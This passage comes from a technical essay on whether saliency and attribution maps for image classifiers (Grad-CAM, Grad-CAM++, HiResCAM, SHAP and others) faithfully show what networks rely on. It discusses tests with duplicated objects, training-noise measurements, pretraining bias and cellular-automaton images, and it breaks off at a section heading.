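Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a similar test, also on VGG-16. On ImageNet photographs, multiplying each image by its map reduced confidence by an average of 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. On the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, which they chose to test images with multiple objects, the reductions were 19.5% and 28.5%. The multiplication can also raise confidence by hiding distractions. On the VOC photographs, this happened less often with Grad-CAM++ (19.0% of images) than with Grad-CAM (21.4%).

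They also measured how much the bright areas overlapped with boxes drawn around the objects. With the map cut off at a quarter of its maximum, the average overlap was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning then compared the two methods' maps for 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of their votes and Grad-CAM 22%, and the remaining votes rated the maps the same.

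These results are fairly weak evidence about multiple instances, because none of the tests compares photographs of one instance with photographs of several. The only evidence for the claim about multiple instances is the hypothetical example and a few pictures of dogs. The confidence test also favours maps with large bright areas, because a map that is bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged and confidence doesn't fall.

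Later comparisons have no clear winner. *Playing the network backward* reduces all maps to the same coarse grid and checks whether the highest-scoring cell lies on the object. Grad-CAM++ was the best existing method on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 Grad-CAM was among the leaders and Grad-CAM++ was not. This test is also a poor measure of how well a method handles multiple instances, since a map can pass by highlighting only one of them.

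Chest X-rays provide a more direct test because some diseases appear in several places at once, such as fluid around both lungs. In research first released in 2021, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 X-rays, and three others outlined them again to provide a human benchmark. The researchers compared both the benchmark outlines and Grad-CAM's bright regions with the first set of outlines, and reported that Grad-CAM did worse when a disease had several instances. Looking at the maps with a radiologist, they saw that Grad-CAM often produced one large bright area instead of marking each instance.

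The revised analysis weakened the statistical result. Going from the fewest instances to the most lowered the overlap by about 0.12 (on a scale from 0 to 1), which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The number of instances also had no significant effect on whether the map's peak fell inside the outline. Size and shape had clearer effects, and small and irregular findings were the hardest to locate. Size may also explain part of the original result, because lung lesions had the most instances on average and the smallest area. In the first version, the radiologists' own overlap also fell as the number of instances rose.

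The merging comes from the maps' low resolution. The Grad-CAM maps were only 14 by 14 positions, and the original X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each position spanned about 143 pixels of the width. If two lesions lie in neighbouring positions, interpolation fills the space between them with the same brightness. Grad-CAM++ starts from the same grid, so changing the weights can't separate the lesions. In the revised version, the researchers tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM++, and Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists' outlines.

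### Highlighting a copy that cannot matter

A brightly highlighted instance can be as misleading as a faint one. To detect a misleading bright instance, researchers need to know that part of the image has no effect on the output, and they can rarely be certain of this with an ordinary photograph.

A common starting point is the grid pointing game (GridPG), which arranges images from different classes in a grid. For each class, it measures how much of the map's positive attribution falls in the right cell:

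$$G_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}R_p^+}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p\in x_j}R_p^+}$$

Here $x_i$ is the cell containing the class in question, and $R_p^+$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. A map confined to that cell scores 1, and a uniform map over a two-by-two grid scores 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that a low score doesn't prove the map is wrong. In one of their grids, two cells contain different breeds of dog. The network processes the whole grid at once, so the features of one dog can raise the network's score for the other breed, and a faithful map should then highlight both dogs.

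A stricter test, called DiFull, runs the convolutional layers on each cell separately and gives every cell its own final classification layers, so other cells cannot affect the score being explained. The top-left and bottom-right cells contain different images of the same class. Only the top-left cell's score is explained, so any attribution to the bottom-right cell is an error.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and all the other class activation methods tested except Layer-CAM highlighted both cells. Rao and colleagues later found the same patterns in deeper and more accurate networks.

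Grad-CAM can highlight both copies of an object when only one affects the class score, because it averages the gradient into a single weight for the whole feature map and so loses where the gradient came from. For example, suppose a feature map with 16 positions has the value 1 at four positions in the top-left cell and four in the bottom-right cell, and 0 elsewhere. If the gradient is 1 at the four top-left positions and 0 everywhere else, the weight is $4/16=0.25$. Grad-CAM multiplies the entire feature map by this weight, so both cells get a brightness of 0.25. The map's GridPG score is 0.5, even though the bottom-right cell contributes nothing to the class score.

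HiResCAM, which *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced, avoids this by leaving out the average:

$$L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, so the top-left positions get 1 and the bottom-right ones get 0. It also fixes the earlier example with the faint instance, where the gradient and the activation are both 1 at every active position, so both instances get a brightness of 1. For networks like ResNet-50, whose gradients don't vary within a feature map, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce maps that differ only in overall scale.

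The results of Rao and colleagues suggest that leaving out the average does little harm. Input times gradient, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels, multiplies values in the same way. It located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM in GridPG and gave almost no attribution to disconnected cells in DiFull. However, any method that depends on local gradients can miss redundant copies when the score is saturated.

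DiFull is an artificial setup, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. In an ordinary network that averages over positions, both copies would contribute to the score, so a Grad-CAM map that highlighted both would be correct. The error can occur only if later layers treat positions differently, as fully connected layers can.

### The same error in a single trained network

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau reported the error in a more conventional network. They fixed some weights in VGG-16's first fully connected layer at zero, which cut off the lower nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. The upper rows still receive information from much of the image, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

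The network was still reasonably accurate after training on ImageNet. Its five most likely answers included the correct label for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the version with no weights removed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested it on images of two objects of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the disconnected strip. Some images combined two ImageNet photographs, and others came from an image generator.

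They measured how much of each map lay in the strip by dividing the map's norm there (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by its norm over the whole image. A uniform map would score about 49 on their scale of 0 to 100, and a faithful map would score 0. On the combined photographs, the averages were:

| Method | Score in the disconnected strip |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
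| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |

The generated images gave similar results. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM here, although it was designed to improve maps of images with several instances. Its coefficients can vary between positions, but it still sums them into a single weight for each feature map. HiResCAM scored exactly zero because the gradient in the disconnected rows is zero.

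Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze a small untrained network with random weights, more than 20 filters and a disconnected lower half. They prove that Grad-CAM's average score over many such networks is positive even in the disconnected half, wherever the image is not completely black. This is not very surprising, because each total is as likely to be negative as positive before Grad-CAM replaces the negative ones with zero, and that replacement makes the average positive. The measurements on the trained network are therefore stronger evidence.

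Suppose a classifier with fully connected layers is given an image of 64 repeated tiles, and its output depends only on the upper-left tile. If its feature maps are the same at every tile, Grad-CAM will highlight all 64 equally. The map can therefore look right to a viewer even though the classifier ignores the other 63 tiles.

### Comparing the maps of several classes

Another line of work changes what the map explains. Grad-CAM normally explains the score of one class, but the decision depends on how that score compares with the others. Networks turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides $e^{S_c}$ by its sum over all classes. If there are two classes with scores of 5 and 3, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and adding 10 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feature that adds 10 to every class's score would be bright in every class's map without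 affecting the decision. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh) lists this kind of shift among the distortions that class activation maps inherit from softmax classifiers.

*CAPE* (Chowdhury, 2024) changes the final step of the classifier so that the contributions of all regions to a class add up to that class's predicted probability. Its maps tend to highlight regions that distinguish one class from another.

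Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, leave the classifier as it is and make the classes compete at each pixel. They first compute an ordinary map $R_k$ for every class $k$ in a chosen set $K$. They then apply a softmax to the scores at each pixel $p$:

$$M_c(p)=\frac{e^{R_c(p)/0.1}}{\sum_{k\in K}e^{R_k(p)/0.1}}$$

The final map for class $c$ is $R_c(p)M_c(p)$ where $M_c(p)$ is more than 0.01 above $1/|K|$, the value it would have if all the classes were equal. The map is zero everywhere else.

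Whether a repeated pattern appears can depend on which classes are compared. Suppose the mesh of a fence scores 0.9 in the maps for both "chain-link fence" and "window screen". If these are the only two classes, $M_c$ is 0.5 for both, which does not exceed an equal share, so the mesh disappears from both maps. Adding an unrelated class for which the mesh scores 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 0.34. $M_c$ is still almost 0.5 for the fence, so the mesh reappears with a score of 0.45. One option Walter and colleagues propose is to compare the most probable classes together with the least probable one, which can preserve shared evidence in this way.

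On 12,500 two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, the method raised the share of Grad-CAM's attribution in the right cell from 0.72 to 0.91 with ResNet-50, and the overlap between the highlighted area and the cell from 0.41 to 0.71. However, the test used the classes present in each grid as the competing classes, and a user would not normally know these. On ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, which often contain many objects, the share inside the target object rose only from 0.15 to 0.18, and the proportion of the object that the map covered fell from 100% to 76%.

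A later version of the paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and seven network architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two. It argues that maps of a single class's score highlight too much because they leave out how the network chooses between classes.

Competition between classes doesn't help distinguish exact copies. If the feature maps have the same values at two copies, Grad-CAM gives both copies the same score in every class's map, and their scores remain equal after the softmax. In the DiFull example, the irrelevant cell would remain as bright as the relevant one whichever classes we compared. To tell the copies apart, a method has to keep the gradient at each position, as HiResCAM does.

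## Why equally accurate networks give different maps of the same structure

Two networks trained on the same images can reach the same accuracy but respond to different parts of a picture. Their attribution maps can then differ even with the same attribution method. Some of these differences come from chance during training, and others from pretraining or the network's design.

### How chance selects among redundant features

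Suppose every training image contains two identical copies of a pattern, $x_1=x_2=1$, and the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ should equal 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give this score. The gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, so it could be $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ or $(0.2,0.8)$ with the same accuracy. With one copy, the weight must be 1. With 64 copies, 63 of the weights can take any value as long as all 64 add up to 1.

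The starting weights, which are usually random, determine the final weights. Training changes each weight in small steps that reduce the error. Because the two inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant. A network that starts at $(0.3,-0.1)$ ends at $(0.7,0.3)$, and one that starts at $(-0.2,0.4)$ ends at $(0.2,0.8)$.

Extra layers can magnify a small initial difference. In a crude model of two layers, each weight is the square of an adjustable number, $w_i=u_i^2$. Each $u_i$ then changes in proportion to its own size, so with small steps the ratio between them stays fixed. Starting weights of 0.01 and 0.0025 become 0.8 and 0.2. In the single-layer version, the same starting weights would become about 0.504 and 0.496.

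If a network is exactly invariant to shifts, its gradient map of a tiling has to repeat, whatever its starting weights. Chance can still affect which part of each tile the network responds to.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves a similar result for a type of two-layer convolutional network. In its simplified example, each class has two features. Both are clearly present in 80% of images, and each appears without the other in 10%. A network quickly learns one of the two features, either with equal probability, and can then classify 90% of the training images. Those images hardly affect the weights any more, and the network memorises the rest because there are too few of them for it to learn the other feature. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones, whichever feature it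 learned.

Real networks seem to behave similarly. Allen-Zhu and Li show heatmaps from ten ResNet-34 networks that highlight different parts of the same cars. A few heatmaps are weak evidence, but the accuracies support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the networks averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of ten networks raised accuracy to 76.9%, which could not happen if their outputs were all the same.

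### The solar-spectrum experiment

The artificial data in *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence* also illustrate this freedom. The classes differed only in a small disturbance at the centre of the spectrum. The researchers started from 700,000 spectra of solar flares, which record brightness at each wavelength. They judged that the best map would highlight only the disturbance and cover it symmetrically.

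In one training run, the Grad-CAM map first highlighted an irrelevant part of the spectrum. After 50 weight updates it began to include part of the disturbance, and eventually it highlighted only the disturbance. The two runs with uneven maps were almost equally accurate, but their maps also gave some importance to two bright spectral lines that were the same in both classes.

The researchers compare the possible solutions to a valley with a flat floor. Every point on the floor has the same low error, and training stops somewhere on it, depending on where it started. They assume that the best explanation lies at the centre of the valley, and they approximate it by averaging the maps $M_k$ of $n$ networks:

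$$\bar M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_k$$

The averaged map covered the disturbance symmetrically, though some weight remained on the two bright lines.

The average map can be symmetric even if no single network's map is, because half the networks may favour the left side of the disturbance and half the right. The paper suggests that including more networks might remove the remaining weight on the lines. This would work if the weight varies randomly between networks, but not if it comes from something they share, such as a tendency of Grad-CAM.

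The researchers trained 50 networks for their actual task, predicting flares. Computing 50 maps for every spectrum took too much computation, so they hand-picked nine networks whose average map closely matched that of all 50. In one example, the averaged map still gave most of the weight to one of two bright lines with very similar shapes. The researchers suggest that the networks may not need both lines. That explains why a network might use only one, but chance alone should not make most networks give more weight to the same one, so a real difference between the lines may play a part. In many other spectra, the two lines got equal weight.

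### Measuring the noise from training

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much photograph maps vary in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023). They trained 30 ResNet18 networks with different random starting weights on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The networks' accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they calculated the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

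$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. For example, if half the networks have the map $(1,0)$ and half have $(0,1)$, then $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both $(0.5,0.5)$ and the ratio is 1. Gradient maps from the ResNet18 networks had an average ratio of only 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the average map. How well the networks classified an image had no correlation with its ratio.

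Most other attribution methods also had ratios below 1:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Grad-CAM's higher ratios do not make it more faithful. An edge detector that ignores the network would give the same map every time, with no noise. If networks use different features, a faithful method should show the differences. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have the lowest ratios because it is more specific to the features each model uses. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits how much its maps can vary.

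Random choices besides the starting weights, such as the order of the training images, also add noise. In a separate comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the ratio for gradient maps only from 0.69 to 0.83. In small networks trained on pictures of clothes, wider layers raised the ratio, while additional layers and nonlinear steps such as ReLU lowered it. The effect of depth fits the example above, in which a second layer magnified a small difference in the starting weights.

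Coarser summaries of maps can be more stable. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, trained three networks, differing only in their random seeds, to estimate from ultrasound videos how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their average errors were 6.82, 6.94 and 6.94, and 46%, 52% and 51% of the highlighted area lay inside the left ventricle. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared models by how their attributions correlate across image regions, and found that these correlations changed little with the seed.

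To reduce the noise, Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of many networks. The noise in an average of $n$ maps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and over 50 networks by about 7. This brings the ratio above 1 for every method in the table. However, it requires training 30 to 50 networks and computing a map with each, which the researchers call rather inefficient.

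Some tilings would need even more networks. If each network relied on one random tile out of 64, a single map would have a ratio of $1/\sqrt{63}\approx0.13$, and averaging 50 maps would raise it only to about 0.9. At least 14 tiles would still be completely dark, because 50 networks can highlight at most 50 tiles.

### What an averaged map explains

Whether averaging is appropriate depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues have in mind researchers who train a network on, say, tissue samples to learn which features predict how a tumour will develop. These researchers use the network only as a tool, so its random peculiarities are a nuisance. But a hospital that wants to check the network it uses needs to know about those peculiarities. If one network in 50 relies on a watermark, the averaged map shows the watermark at only a fiftieth of its strength in that network's map.

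The two-copy example has the same problem. The maps $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$ average to $(0.5,0.5)$, which is wrong for both networks because covering the first copy lowers one network's score by 0.7 and the other's by 0.3.

It is correct, however, for an ensemble, a classifier that averages the scores of all the networks. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\Big(\frac1n\sum_k S_k(x)\Big)=\frac1n\sum_k\nabla S_k(x)$$

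The same is true of occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values if all the networks use the same baseline. It is not always true of Grad-CAM, which sets negative totals to zero in each network's map before the averaging. Using the whole ensemble for predictions is therefore one way to make an averaged map faithful, but it requires running every network on every image.

Distillation trains a single network, which takes less computation to run than an ensemble, to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their setting, such a network learns both features of each class. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the accuracy of ResNet-34 from 71.7% to 73.7%. A distilled network's map might therefore show more of the redundant evidence. Researchers could test this by repeating the noise measurements on distilled networks.

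An averaged map may be incomplete even as an explanation of the task. If wheels are easier to learn than headlights, most networks may rely on wheels, and the average will understate how useful headlights are. Woerl and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over starting weights does not remove the influence of the network's design.

### Unequal attribution across stacked images

Averaging also fails when all the networks start with the same bias. In the two-copy example, if every network started at $(0.3,-0.1)$, every map would be $(0.7,0.3)$ and so would the average. Something similar can happen with pretraining, where networks for specialised images start from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

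*Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* found such a bias in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel instead of classifying the whole image. Electron microscopy can record tissue as a series of slices. The pretrained networks took red, green and blue channels as input, so the researchers filled those channels with three consecutive greyscale slices, which were similar but not identical. The task was to segment the middle slice, so more attribution to that slice may be justified. The outer two have equivalent roles, so they should get equal attribution on average, though not necessarily in every image.

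The researchers compared the attribution scores of the two outer slices using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must change to match the other set. For example, the distance between the scores 10, 20, 30 and 5, 15, 25 is 5. It takes no account of where in the image the scores occur. On images of brain tissue, one type of network gave these results with gradient maps:

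| Starting weights | Distance between outer slices | Segmentation accuracy (Dice score, maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on colour photographs | 30.6 | 0.936 |
| Random | 9.6 | 0.928 |
| Pretrained, with green weights copied to all channels | 0.28 | 0.935 |

Copying the green weights almost removed the asymmetry with hardly any loss of accuracy. Copying the red or blue weights, or using the average of all three, had much the same effect. The first layer of a network has separate weights for each channel. If these start out equal, swapping the outer slices makes no difference to the output before training. The two slices are similar enough that training changes their weights in similar ways, so the weights stay close, as in the two-copy example.

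The improvement was smaller with other attribution methods. With occlusion, the distance fell only from 22.2 to 9.8, slightly above the 8.5 for random starting weights. The networks therefore probably use the two slices less equally than the near-perfect symmetry of the gradient maps suggests. A more direct test would reverse the order of the slices and measure how much the segmentation changes.

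### Whole and partial motifs

A network's design can also determine which features it learns. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, studied this with DNA motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and inserted one to five motifs into each, chosen from those of 12 proteins. The networks had to identify which proteins' motifs each sequence contained.

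Each network had two convolutional layers, and the filters in the first were 19 letters long. Koo and Eddy varied how many neighbouring positions the first pooling step combined, and adjusted the second pooling step to keep the total reduction the same. The networks performed about equally well, but their first-layer filters were very different:

| Positions combined in first pooling step | AUC (1 is perfect) | First-layer filters that match an inserted motif |
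|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% |

Suppose one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG. If pooling combines only a few positions, it preserves the order of CAC and GTG, so the second layer can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. If pooling combines 20 positions, the order is lost, and the first layer has to detect the whole motif. Koo and Eddy explain that if a network can already assemble motifs from their parts, there is no further pressure on its first layer to learn whole motifs.

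Filter length mattered less than pooling. With filters of only nine letters, the share that matched was 3.3% when pooling combined four positions and 98.0% when it combined 25. Very short filters were a problem only with heavy pooling. With three-letter filters, the AUC was 0.968 when pooling combined two positions but 0.648 when it combined 50.

Han and Kim cite these results as showing that an accurate model's attributions can fail to match a known feature, but Koo and Eddy measured filters, not attribution maps. A network that assembles a motif from its parts still depends on the whole motif, and a faithful map could highlight all of it. For the same reason, an image classifier whose first-layer filters detect only fragments of a tile may still use the rest of the tile.

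### Different kinds of model

The most extensive recent comparison of different kinds of model uses tabular data, in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as a person's age. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 data sets, and compared their SHAP attributions only where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

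Part of this gap has a mathematical explanation. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, regardless of the other features. A tree-based model can learn that experience matters more for people with a certain education, so the attribution for experience can also depend on education.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model, not randomness in training, causes the disagreement. The main control compared XGBoost, one of the tree-based methods, with retrained versions of itself, and the correlation was exactly 1.000 every time. This is a weak test because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the retrained models were probably identical. In another comparison, 34.4% of pairs of neural networks had correlations below 0.5, close to the overall figure, so randomness in training seems to matter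 a great deal for neural networks. A preliminary test on handwritten digits gave a similar rate of 32.2%, but it was small and lacked the main study's controls.

For photographs and other realistic images, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* provides more relevant evidence, although its networks predicted ratings instead of classes. Maps from similarly accurate architectures generally agreed weakly, and some of the networks relied on different information. The two VGG networks predicted how authentic an image looked mainly from its quality, which correlates strongly with authenticity ratings. Maps from the same architecture were mostly stable across ten training runs, but the researchers retrained only the last few layers and kept the pretrained ones fixed. All ten versions therefore had the same feature maps, and fully retrained networks might have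 disagreed much more.

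## Cellular automata images: testing maps where the location of the pattern is known

If equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of an image, a strange-looking map may still correctly show what a network relies on. To check the map, researchers need to know in advance which parts of the image could have helped with the decision. Cellular automata can provide images for which this is known. A one-line rule generates a practically unlimited number of different patterns, and scrambling one part of an image removes the pattern from that part only.

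### Two rows of rule 30

An elementary cellular automaton is a rule for turning one row of black and white pixels into the next. Each new pixel depends on three pixels in the row above: the one directly above it and that pixel's left and right neighbours. With 0 for black and 1 for white, there are eight possible combinations, and the rule lists a result for each. This is rule 30:

| Three pixels above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
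|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The results form the binary number 00011110, which is 30. There are $2^8=256$ such rules.

Lei and colleagues illustrate rule 30 with the starting row 1001110110. The row wraps around, so the left neighbour of the first pixel is the last pixel. The first new pixel therefore depends on 0, 1, 0 and becomes 1. The second depends on 1, 0, 0 and also becomes 1. The fifth depends on 1, 1, 1 and becomes 0. The complete second row is 1111000100. Applying the rule again gives 1000101111, and so on down the image. A different random starting row produces a different image.

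Rule 90 is simpler. A new pixel is the XOR of the pixels to its upper left and upper right, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

The same relation between a pixel and those above it holds throughout each image, even though most of these images are not periodic. If the task is to detect the rule, almost any part of the image is redundant evidence.

For each automaton image, Lei and colleagues made a negative example by shuffling its pixels. Both images have the same number of white pixels, so the network has to use the arrangement of the pixels rather than overall brightness. This comparison is fair for rule 30, but less so for rules that die out. Rule 8 produces a white pixel only from 011, so every row from the third on is black. Shuffling scatters the few white pixels over the whole image, which a network could detect without learning the rule. Even for rule 30, a network only has to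 distinguish the pattern from randomness. Adding rule 90 images as negatives would test whether it can distinguish one rule from another.

### How well networks learn the rules

Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, showed that convolutional networks can represent any cellular automaton, which gave good reason to expect them to do well. Lei and colleagues tested VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, all pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Starting from the pretrained weights, they retrained either only the fully connected layers at the end or all the layers.

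VGG19 became nearly perfect on 224-by-224 images of rule 30 within 100 passes through the training data, whether it was retrained or fine-tuned. It was also trained on smaller images of each of the 256 elementary rules. The retrained network was perfect on all of them, but the fine-tuned network fell short on four rules that can produce chaotic patterns.

Other automata have more pixel values and larger neighbourhoods. With $n_s$ possible values and $k$ neighbours, the rule's table has $n_s^{1+k}$ entries. Lei and colleagues measure difficulty by the logarithm of that number:

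$$S=(1+k)\ln n_s$$

An elementary rule has $S=\ln 8\approx2.08$. The networks began to fail as $S$ approached 10, which corresponds to a table of about 22,000 entries. The attribution tests used only elementary rules, well below this limit.

### Two rules in one image

Lei and colleagues next tested how much of the pattern a network needs by leaving a square in the centre intact and shuffling the rest of the image. On elementary rules, GoogleNet lost almost no accuracy until the square had nearly vanished. On harder rules, with $S=7.62$, accuracy fell steadily as the square shrank. A small piece of a simple pattern can therefore be enough to classify it, at least for a network trained on such images.

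They then put two rules in the same image, one on the left and one on the right. In the negative examples, they shuffled the two sides separately. Either side was enough to determine the label, so a network could ignore the other. They tested 18 pairs, ranging from an easy rule on the left and a very hard one on the right ($S=3.47$ and $18.02$) to the reverse. The boundary divided the image either 50:50 or 80:20.

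GoogleNet's accuracy mostly matched what Lei and colleagues expected from using the easier rule alone, whichever side of the image that rule's pattern was on and even when the pattern covered only a fifth of the image. VGG19 and ResNet18 behaved similarly. Lei and colleagues conclude that networks inevitably learn the simplest pattern that strongly predicts the label. They call this shortcut learning, although the simpler pattern here is as valid a basis for the label as the harder one.

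Accuracy is only indirect evidence for this conclusion. If the easy rule alone gives nearly 100%, using the other rule as well can't raise accuracy much, so the result doesn't show whether the network uses both. Pairs of similar difficulty are more informative. A network that combined the two rules should do better than it would with either alone, but GoogleNet did worse than the easier rule alone would predict. That counts against the network combining them, though accuracy on harder rules also falls when they cover less of the image. A more direct test would be to shuffle only the easier side of the test images. If the network then rejected them, it would have been ignoring the harder pattern.

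### The quadrant test

For the attribution test, Lei and colleagues divided each 50-by-50-pixel image into quadrants. They left one intact and shuffled the rows of another, the columns of a third, and both rows and columns of the fourth. In one version, the intact quadrant was always at the top left, the one with shuffled rows at the top right, the one with shuffled columns at the bottom left, and the one with both shuffled at the bottom right. In the other, the positions were random for each image. Each rule had 8,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and test accuracy was close to 100% in both versions.

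They expected a good map to give the intact quadrant the most importance, followed by shuffled rows, shuffled columns and finally both. The fractional importance of a quadrant $q$ is its share of the map's total attribution. If $R_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, and we use absolute values so that positive and negative scores don't cancel, this is

$$F_q=\frac{\sum_{p\in q}|R_p|}{\sum_{p}|R_p|}$$

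The signal-to-noise ratio compares the intact quadrant with the one where both rows and columns are shuffled:

$$\mathrm{S/N}=\frac{F_{\text{intact}}}{F_{\text{both}}}$$

A map that does not depend on the pattern should have a share of about 0.25 in each quadrant and a ratio of 1. If the shares are 0.50, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.10, the ratio is 0.50/0.10 = 5. This ratio is unrelated to the one Woerl and colleagues used to compare maps from different networks.

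Lei and colleagues averaged the shares over about 1,000 automaton images that the networks classified with at least 90% confidence. With fixed positions, several methods had a ratio of about 5 on VGG19, especially after full retraining. Of the methods that send a signal backwards through the network, only deconvolution failed on VGG19. But on the retrained GoogleNet and ResNet18, only two methods passed.

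With random positions, the ratios fell for every method, though less for fully retrained networks. Deconvolution's ratio was close to 1. On the fine-tuned VGG19, guided backpropagation did best, followed by the gradient and input times gradient. Apart from deconvolution's, these maps gave more than a quarter of the total only to the intact quadrant. Lei and colleagues found that the fine-tuned VGG19 favoured features in the top-left corner, wherever the intact quadrant was.

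Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation all failed. These are local methods, which change part of the input and rerun the network. Lei and colleagues call them "utterly inadequate" and conclude that researchers should not use attribution methods developed for one architecture on another.

Both conclusions may be too strong. The test records where the pattern is, but a faithful map should show what the network uses, which may be something else. The alternative explanations below are analysis based on the published settings and the networks' standard designs, not experimental results.

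### How much of the intact quadrant does a network need?

The intact quadrant is 25 by 25 pixels and, for rule 30, contains $24\times23=552$ complete relations between a new pixel and the three above it. In a shuffled image with equal numbers of black and white pixels, each relation holds by chance about half the time. Ten relations side by side involve only 22 pixels, and all ten hold by chance in about 1 in 1,024 shuffled images. So a network could classify images almost perfectly using 22 of the quadrant's 625 pixels.

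Other experiments make such partial use plausible. In *Comparing Elementary Cellular Automata Classifications with a Convolutional Neural Network*, Comelli, Pinel and Bouvry trained a simple network on small extracts of automaton patterns. It was over 99% accurate on three schemes for classifying automata.

Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, trained ResNet-18 to detect a known automaton image at low contrast in simulated camera noise. The best possible detector combines evidence from every pixel, so using only part of the pattern lowers sensitivity. On four rules that settle into repetitive patterns, the network's sensitivity was on average 18% below the best possible. On four irregular rules, including rule 30, it was only about a third of the best possible. Networks may therefore be poor at combining all the evidence in an irregular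 pattern, but they could still classify noise-free images perfectly.

A map with a small bright patch inside the intact quadrant may thus be faithful. But the patch's small size doesn't explain a low signal-to-noise ratio, because a patch anywhere in the quadrant counts fully towards that quadrant's share.

The expected ranking of the other quadrants is also less certain than it seems. If shuffling the rows means changing their order, on average about one of the 24 pairs of neighbouring rows stays together, which preserves about 22 of the 552 relations. Changing the order of the columns preserves only about one relation, because each relation needs three neighbouring columns. The ranking is therefore right for rule 30, but even the quadrant with shuffled rows contains little of the pattern, so a map that gives it almost no importance may be correct.

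The ranking is wrong for some other rules, such as rule 204, which copies every row unchanged and so fills the whole image with vertical stripes. Reordering the rows has no effect, and reordering the columns produces different vertical stripes. The paper describes the fourth treatment in two ways, as shuffling all the pixel values and as shuffling both rows and columns. If it only reordered rows and columns, all four quadrants would still be striped and equally informative, and a faithful map could have a ratio of 1. An average over many rules combines such cases with rules like 30.

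### When a shuffled quadrant affects the decision

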